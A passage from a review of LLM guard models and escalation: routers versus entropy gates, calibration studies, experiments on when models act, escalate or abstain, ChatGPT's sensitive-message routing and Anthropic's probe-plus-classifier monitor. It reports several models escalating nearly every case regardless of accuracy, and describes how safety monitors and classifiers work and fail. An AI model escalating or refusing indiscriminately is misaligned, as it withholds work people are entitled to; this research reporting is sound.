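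A router that used a separate text encoder did much worse on unfamiliar inputs, as did routers that used earlier layers of the small model. The useful information was apparently in both the text and how the small model had processed it.

### The router against entropy

The uncertainty gate in this study sends an input to the large model when the entropy of the small model's verdict is above 0.5 bits, which with two options means a confidence below about 0.89. To compare the methods, Lee and colleagues computed a *routing F1*, with inputs labelled 1 as the positive class.

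| Dataset | Entropy | Entropy after temperature scaling | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| ToxicChat | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts and replies | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| XSTest | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Entropy did better than the router only on OpenAI Moderation. The same was true when the larger model was IBM's Granite Guardian, although the router's average was again much higher (0.53, against 0.36 for entropy). Lee and colleagues warn that a trained router depends on how representative its training data are, and all of this router's examples came from WildGuardMix. That may explain its weaker result on OpenAI Moderation, but the router did well on ToxicChat, which was also outside its training data.

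With the two Meta models, the routed system performed about as well as the large model alone and added less delay than any uncertainty gate. With Granite Guardian, some uncertainty gates improved the final verdicts slightly more than the router did on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, but they were slower because they used the large model more often.

### Why calibration appeared to hurt

Temperature scaling cut the entropy gate's average score by half because the cut-off stayed at 0.5 bits when the scale changed. Scaling keeps two-option verdicts in the same order of confidence, so it can't have worsened the ranking, and the drop isn't evidence against calibration.

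If the fitted temperature was 2.5, a confidence of 0.89 would fall to 0.70, and even 0.99 would fall to 0.86, below the cut-off. The gate would then escalate every input with an original confidence below about 0.995. That could be most inputs if the small model is usually very confident.

The WildGuardMix result fits this explanation. Only 5.09% of the inputs were worth escalating to the large model, so a gate that escalated everything would have a routing F1 of 0.097. The gate with temperature scaling scored 0.105, so if it caught every input worth escalating, it must have escalated about 92% of inputs. A gate that escalated almost nothing could also score this low, but Lee and colleagues report that the uncertainty gates used the large model too often.

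An invented example with 1,000 inputs, 50 of them worth escalating, shows how to undo the damage.

| Gate | Inputs escalated | Useful escalations | Routing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 bits, before scaling | 150 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.5 bits, after scaling | 900 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Above 0.88 bits, after scaling | 150 | 30 | 0.30 |

With a temperature of 2.5, raising the cut-off to 0.88 bits selects exactly the same 150 inputs as before.

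Lee and colleagues also tried two other corrections, which can change how inputs rank by confidence. *Contextual calibration* runs the guard model on blank text and corrects for any lean towards one verdict. *Batch calibration* estimates the lean from the model's average output over many inputs. If a model calls blank text safe with a probability of 0.9, contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "harmful" by nine for every input. A "harmful" verdict with a confidence of 0.80 then rises to 0.97, while a "safe" verdict with the same confidence changes to "harmful" with a confidence of 0.69. The average routing F1 fell to 0.29 after contextual calibration and 0.20 after batch calibration. Part of those drops may reflect a real loss of ranking quality.

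### Can the small model tell what the large one knows?

Lee and colleagues argue that a small model, "even with perfect calibration, cannot predict what the larger model knows". This narrow claim is right, because confidence in the fast answer gives no information about the second step.

The published F1 scores imply that the small model made roughly 176 to 218 errors on the 1,689 WildGuardMix exchanges. The oracle escalated 86 exchanges, so the large model could correct between 39% and 49% of the errors. If a gate escalated every error and nothing else, more than half of its escalations would therefore fail to correct the error, and its routing F1 would be between 0.57 and 0.66.

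That is well short of a perfect score, as expected from the argument. But the trained router scored only 0.54 on this dataset, so knowing exactly when the small model was wrong would have been enough to beat it.

The router doesn't have direct access to the large model's knowledge either. Its only information about the large model comes from the training labels. Lee and colleagues tried adding the large model's internal activity as an input, which improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large model every time.

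The router may outperform entropy because it learned which errors the large model corrects, or because the small model's internal activity is a better guide to its errors than its final probability. Training a second router on the same activity to predict only whether the small model is wrong could separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report such a test. The comparison also favours the router because it learned from labelled examples, whereas the entropy gate used a fixed, untuned cut-off.

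The rest of their claim, that such a model "therefore cannot reduce the error", is too strong. On WildGuardMix, plain entropy had a routing F1 of 0.29, while escalating half of the inputs at random would score about 0.09. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence alone is enough for a gate if the second model is equally reliable on every input.

Lee and colleagues also prove that the average loss of the routed system is at most

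oracle's loss + M × √(probability of a wrong routing choice),

where M measures how much the two models' losses typically differ. The bound gets tighter as the router improves. However, the proof works for any routing rule, including an entropy gate, so it is no reason in itself to prefer a trained router.

### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of this question. It tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks, some with user prompts and some with chatbot replies. Most of the models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even the best models averaged an ECE of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies.

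Calibration was much worse on adversarial prompts, which are rewritten to get past safety measures. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. The WildGuard model had the lowest ECE, and its F1 on the same prompts was 0.928. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13 of the 35 percentage points. If both figures describe the same verdicts, WildGuard must have been underconfident in many correct ones. A confidence gate might then escalate attacks unnecessarily, which is safer than letting them through.

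Liu and colleagues tried the same three corrections as Lee and colleagues, with mixed results. Contextual calibration helped most models on prompts, but on replies it raised the ECE of the best model, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 33.3%. Temperature scaling worked better when it was fitted on examples from the dataset being tested. On WildGuardMix prompts, it reduced the ECE of Meta's first Llama Guard from 28.6% to 26.0% when fitted on a different dataset, and to 19.9% when fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples.

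They also tested how Llama Guard 3 judged a blank reply, which can't be harmful. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's prompt was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe. Its confidence in a verdict on a reply can therefore come largely from the prompt.

These models are now old, and the study measured calibration, not whether confidence ranked errors well enough for a gate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both on about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless. It tested six general-purpose models and four guard models. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures ranging from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

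Hu then computed what would happen if a human reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The last column shows the error rate on the items the model would still decide alone.

| Model | ECE before scaling | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 14% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17% | 8% |

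Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had nearly the same expected calibration error (ECE), but confidence predicted errors much better for the Qwen model. Token probabilities ranked errors better than stated confidence for all six models, even though stated confidence was better calibrated. The gains also appeared within individual benchmarks, unlike in Bailo's Doom experiment, where confidence mostly distinguished between types of situations.

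A single confidence score also doesn't show which way a model errs. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content as harmful, and its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. An engineer using this model might review its "harmful" verdicts even at high confidence and trust its "safe" ones at lower confidence.

The guard models in Hu's study raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models were on average, but their confidence was not consistently better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Google's ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. When it confidently labels an item safe, it may be correct under that policy, so a confidence gate wouldn't necessarily catch these misses.

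### Changing how a guard model reaches its verdict

An ordinary guard model predicts a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages shortcuts. When they gave several guard models a prompt a few words at a time, the models' confidence jumped at the phrase "credit card details". Moving the phrase could reverse the verdict.

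Their own guard model instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

A positive score means "unsafe", and the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts the score into a probability. The model has to account for the whole text, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard model.

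Reasoning before the verdict may have the opposite effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models that also read images. The model that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. For the model that reasoned first, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, as would be expected if the verdict just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. A gate placed after such a model would have almost no differences in confidence to use.

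### Newer gates and routers

Several recent systems still use uncertainty. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a classifier that adds more complex calculations only while its partial verdict remains uncertain. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a pair of guard models, suggests using the larger one to review cases that the smaller one flags as uncertain.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) deals with the cut-off problem by choosing the cut-off on separate validation data. The chosen cut-off minimizes errors, with an extra penalty for blocking harmless questions, while keeping the average response time below a limit. A simple classifier judges each query, and a model with 322 million parameters takes over when the classifier's confidence is below 0.70. In a live test, the classifier settled 123 of 130 queries, and the system made one error. The classifier was poorly calibrated (its expected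 calibration error on a larger test set was 13%), so good calibration was apparently not essential once the cut-off had been tuned. But this was a small test by a single author, on Chinese questions about law and compliance.

A trained system can also use uncertainty signals as inputs. Hu describes a system by Bachar and colleagues (2026) that uses token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence to learn when to escalate to human moderators. Such a system can learn how much weight to give each signal, so nobody has to pick one in advance.

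*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sorts inputs by subject rather than by uncertainty. It predicts which of five areas of risk, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, an input belongs to and sends it to one or more small guard models trained for those areas, or lets it through as safe. On familiar data, the system identified the type of harm only slightly better than a single fine-tuned guard model (a category F1 of 72.2% compared with 71.8%). On data from new sources, it scored 53.0%, compared with 46.4% for the best single model. Routing by subject could suit moral questions if some models handle certain kinds of dilemma better, but it wouldn't identify the hard cases within a subject.

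Mo and colleagues used disagreement between models to decide which conversations humans should label. Three language models judged each of 32,460 conversations, and the researchers accepted a label only when all three agreed on whether the conversation was safe and which rules it broke. They sent the other 12,327 conversations (38%) to human annotators.

Disagreement on this scale also matters for routers, because they are trained and tested on the labels. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which covers choosing between models more generally, finds that poor ranking limits the use of the simpler model more than poor calibration does. It also warns that no gate can route inputs efficiently between some pairs of models, because the simpler model's disadvantage depends mostly on noisy labels or chance.

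## Act or Escalate: do models act on their own uncertainty?

In most of the systems described so far, a rule outside the model uses a confidence score to determine what happens next. A model can also make that decision itself. For example, an AI agent that screens loan applications can act on its own verdict or escalate the case to a person. This works only if the model's choice depends on how likely its verdict is to be wrong and how much an error would matter.

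DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on this choice. They treat it as a comparison of two costs.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that the model's verdict is right, c_ask the cost of a person's time, and c_error the cost of a wrong verdict. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_error, and escalating always costs c_ask. Escalating is cheaper when c_ask < (1 − p) × c_error, which means when

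p < 1 − c_ask / c_error.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. When p is 0.70, acting is on average 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 times as bad as escalating, so the model should escalate. When p is 0.80, acting is on average 0.8 times as bad, so it should act. The threshold is 50% if an error is twice as bad as an escalation, 90% if it is 10 times as bad and 98% if it is 50 times as bad.

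Miscalibration changes the threshold at which a model acts. A model that overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points and applies the 75% rule will act whenever its real chance is above 60%.

### Escalating to a person or to more reasoning

The formula assumes that the person is always right. That is true by definition in this study, because the correct answer is whatever people decided in the original data. Deliberation can fail, so the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived for passing a case to a second model applies instead:

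p < p_slow − c_ask / c_error,

where p_slow is the chance of being right after deliberation and c_ask is now the cost of deliberating.

Suppose that, in the case of the son who hides his mother's diagnosis, the fast answer has a 60% chance of matching what the user would conclude. With a cost ratio of 4, the model should leave the decision to the user, because 60% is below the 75% threshold for acting. If further reasoning can't raise the 60%, the model should deliberate only when its confidence is below 60% − 25% = 35%, so it shouldn't deliberate here. The same confidence can therefore justify asking a person without justifying further reasoning.

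Deliberation also usually costs much less than a person's time. If an error is 100 times as bad as having to deliberate, the threshold is one percentage point below p_slow, so the decision to deliberate depends almost entirely on how much the reasoning helps.

Both kinds of escalation need an accurate estimate of p. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studies an AI agent that can hand a task to another agent partway through an answer. He proves a bound on the excess cost that depends on how well calibrated the agent's running estimate of success is. Confident errors are the main obstacle, because the agent sees no reason to hand over the task when it makes them.

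### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used four sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the researchers used a second prompt to ask the model whether to implement its answer or escalate to a human.

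Most prompts also included a *signal*, a sentence about how well a simple rule predicts such cases. In one signal, lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The percentage varied across signals, so the researchers could see how the escalation rate changed with the stated accuracy.

Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the overall rates differed greatly. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the *implicit threshold*.

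| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

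These prompts did not specify costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

### Inferring confidence from escalation rates

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behavior rather than asking for it. They removed the signal and compared the new escalation rate with the rates when the signal was present. Suppose a model escalates 40% of hotel bookings without a signal and also 40% when the signal gives an accuracy of 80%. Its *self-estimated accuracy* is then 80%. If it is right on only 70% of those bookings, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

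By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were more often underconfident. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors canceled out. It underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments, the task closest to safety filtering.

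Models' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict their implicit thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but was also one of the two models most inclined to escalate. A high escalation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsure of its answers.

The method assumes that a model treats an accuracy figure in the prompt the same way as its own estimate of how hard the case is. It may not, since a sentence about past applicants could also change how cautious the model is. Some of the curves went both up and down, which makes it harder to match one escalation rate to one accuracy. The method's estimates also describe groups of cases, so they don't show whether a model escalates the cases it gets wrong.

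### Stating the cost, thinking and fine-tuning

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that group of cases was below 75%, or acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no thinking | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
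| More thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more thinking | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are a somewhat unfair test, because the models could not know the cost ratio. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more informative. When the prompt stated the cost, thinking improved decisions by about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without a stated cost, thinking made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate too little. The tests with more thinking used only 50 scenarios per condition.

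A gate meant to save computation saves less if the model has to reason to decide well whether to escalate, though that reasoning could be much shorter than a full moral argument.

Fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, calculating the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It also made the right choice every time on the film data, which was left out of training.

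The prompt still supplied the accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested.

Even the 84% score overstates the model's ability, because it is an average over six cost ratios, and at most of them making the same choice for every case is usually right. Given a made-up accuracy of 80%, the model acts on every case at ratios of 2 and 4, where the thresholds are 50% and 75%, and escalates every case at ratios of 8 and above, where the thresholds start at 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, where the details of the case matter more, it scored only 48% to 68%. The training taught the model to apply a cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, and nobody can put a reliable accuracy figure in the prompt for a moral dilemma.

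### Moral dilemmas in the appendix

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. Content filters prevented them from testing the two GPT-5 models. A prediction counted as right if it matched the human choice in the data.

| Model | Escalated with signal | Escalated without signal | Accuracy with signal | Accuracy without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
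| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3% | 70.6% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.0% | 94.6% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.4% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 65.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7% | 99.9% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 70.2% | 68.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models recognize how uncertain ethical dilemmas are. The high escalation rates are defensible, since every accuracy in the table is below the 75% threshold for a cost ratio of 4. They contrast with the kidney experiment, where models rarely chose to flip a coin. The two experiments used mostly different models, but asking separately about escalation may reveal caution that a forced verdict hides.

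It is less clear that uncertainty caused the caution. Without the signal, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 39.5%, yet it escalated slightly less often. Several of these models also escalated often on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.5-9B provides the best evidence that the subject itself mattered. Its implicit threshold on the other tasks was 56%, so at 61% accuracy it would be expected to escalate less than half the time, but it escalated 68% of the dilemmas. It might have been responding to uncertainty or just to the fact that people would die.

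Escalation rates this high help little in choosing which dilemmas deserve more thought. Mistral Small escalated every dilemma when it had no signal, so its decisions didn't distinguish clear cases from contested ones.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Two other 2026 studies examine the link between confidence and action more directly. In both, the model could *abstain* (decline to answer) instead of escalating.

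*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models answered with a single number and no written reasoning. In the first phase, they had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the token probability, corrected by temperature scaling. In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one.

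Confidence from the first phase predicted whether a model would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily it could be answered from Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, did the same for 25 where the preference was weak, and took the difference. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without this change, 7.0% when they added the difference to its activity, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

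This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the adjustment could partly be pushing the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, though not at the right point. The fitted model puts its 50% point at

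stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6 (in percent).

At a confidence of 80%, this gives about 46%. GPT-4o would therefore usually abstain at a stated threshold of 60%, even though its confidence was well above that. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

Abstaining based on confidence also didn't separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones very well. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second phase, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. If a gate escalated those questions, most of the extra deliberation would go to questions the model would have answered correctly without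 it.

### Evidence that penalties don't change abstention

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, changed the stakes instead. In their test, called RiskEval, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × λ, which is above zero when

c > λ / (1 + λ).

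This is the same threshold in another form. If λ is the penalty for an error, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + λ less, so the threshold for answering is 1 − 1/(1 + λ). That is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from school mathematics, advanced science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and the models gave a confidence with each answer. As the penalty rose, the models hardly abstained more often, even on questions they usually got wrong, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

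An earlier study, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), similarly found that 11 leading models almost never abstained when told of penalties ranging from 1 to 100.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly test different things. Kumaran and colleagues' second phase shows which questions a model declines under one set of instructions, while Wang and colleagues show whether it declines more questions when the penalty for errors increases. A model with a fixed internal threshold could use its confidence to choose which questions to decline and still decline no more of them under a larger penalty.

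The studies also measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues relied mainly on token probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used stated confidence, which they acknowledge may differ from the model's internal estimate. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, though each helped predict abstention. But this difference can't easily explain the flat response to penalties. At a penalty of 100, a model that followed the scoring rule would answer every question only if its confidence was above 99% on each one.

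The evidence conflicts on whether models can change their threshold when told to. GPT-4o did so in the fourth phase, but the models in RiskEval did not. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was given the threshold as a percentage and told to rate its confidence first, whereas the RiskEval models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. The RiskEval models were also asked for their best answer, which may have discouraged them from abstaining.

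*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often models abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, with a stated threshold for answering. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention.

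Stating the threshold as a percentage isn't enough, at least for small models. Moon also gave models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Two of the somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold fairly well. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. The fine-tuned model in *Act or Escalate?* had the same weakness. These models could apply a cost rule to a number in the prompt but had trouble applying it to their own uncertainty.

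### Applying the rule outside the model

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the optimal threshold to the model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
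|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule improved all ten models' scores, but none scored above zero, which a model would earn by always abstaining. The models' stated confidence was too high, so the rule still allowed too many wrong answers. Stated confidence was therefore more useful than the models' own decisions suggested, but it wasn't good enough for exams this hard and penalties this large.

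In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a verdict is right, then compares costs to decide whether a human should review it. In its main setting, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an uncaught error, so a verdict goes to review when its estimated chance of being right is below 36%. With two possible labels, the token probability of the chosen label can't be that low, so a gate that used that probability directly would never escalate. The separate model's estimate can fall below 36% because it can identify cases where the moderation model is usually wrong.

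A rule applied outside the model still needs labelled examples. Moon corrected P(True) on one set of trivia questions, then used the corrected score to decide which questions to answer in another set. At a threshold of 75%, this scored worse than never answering. A correction fitted on clear moral cases could also fail on contested ones, where there are no agreed answers to check it against.

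## ChatGPT and Anthropic's classifiers: escalation triggered by content

A *content trigger* escalates a case because of its subject, even if the model is completely confident in its fast answer. OpenAI has used one in ChatGPT for conversations with people in distress. Anthropic and Google have built others to detect dangerous requests.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive messages

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI didn't list the fast model's confidence, but it also trained the router on measured correctness, so the router may have learned which questions the fast model tends to get wrong.

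On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's reasons were that reasoning models spend longer working through the context, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. These reasons all concern the reasoning model, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the fast model was unsure about such conversations.

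By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, and each switch was temporary. It could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for these conversations, so slower reasoning was already only one possible response.

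OpenAI soon kept the content trigger but stopped using it to send conversations to a reasoning model. The 3 October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions. Sensitive conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, partly because it replied sooner.

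### Why a fast model could replace the reasoning model

Escalation is worthwhile only while the second step is sufficiently better than the first. OpenAI apparently closed the gap between the two by training the fast model to do better. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of GPT-5 Instant's replies that a grading model found free of disallowed content.

| Test | August version | October version |
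|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which probably exaggerates the improvement. The table also has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so it can't confirm that the two models performed equally well.

The change suggests that slower reasoning can be a temporary remedy when people can say in advance what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and that more than 170 clinicians contributed ideal responses, ratings or advice. A fast model can learn from such material and then respond without working everything out again.

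This is harder for contested moral dilemmas. Even the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The change at OpenAI therefore isn't evidence that reasoning is unnecessary for an unfamiliar dilemma.

### What the routing does now

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and Go plan subscribers to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Storyboard18 wrote that this removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them. But according to OpenAI's notes, most of these conversations had stopped going to a reasoning model two months earlier.

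It is unclear what the routing does in late 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February, so the October rule can't still apply in its original form. The model release notes up to 28 May list no replacement rule.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that month, describes another approach and doesn't mention routing. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The notes can supply a fact missing from the latest message. In tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

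### How often the trigger is wrong

None of these OpenAI publications gives an error rate for the routing, but the October 2025 post explains why false alarms are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

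That may be tolerable if a flag only changes which model replies, but it would be unacceptable if every flag ended the conversation. Some users objected even to the change of model. The Decoder reported one user's tests in which harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered a switch, as did questions about the model's own persona. Other users found similar results. The tests were informal, so they don't reliably measure how often this happens.

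OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity.

Common Sense Media, an organization that reviews technology for families, later tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour on new accounts without triggering an alert to the linked parent, though they did trigger alerts on older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations. ChatGPT also failed to direct the supposed teenager to help in more than 25% of the cases that required it. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* notes that the institute behind the test is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation.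 The test didn't cover routing, but parental alerts, like routing, depend on detecting what a conversation is about.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic has published much more about the performance of its content trigger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for requests and replies related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange while the chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its reply. At each token, the probe computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The system smooths this score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word is less likely to cause a flag.

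If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then combines both scores, which are log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% chance that the exchange is harmful) and the classifier gives −4 (about 2%), the final score is −0.7 (about 33%). The classifier can therefore override a false alarm from the probe, although the probe's score still affects the result.

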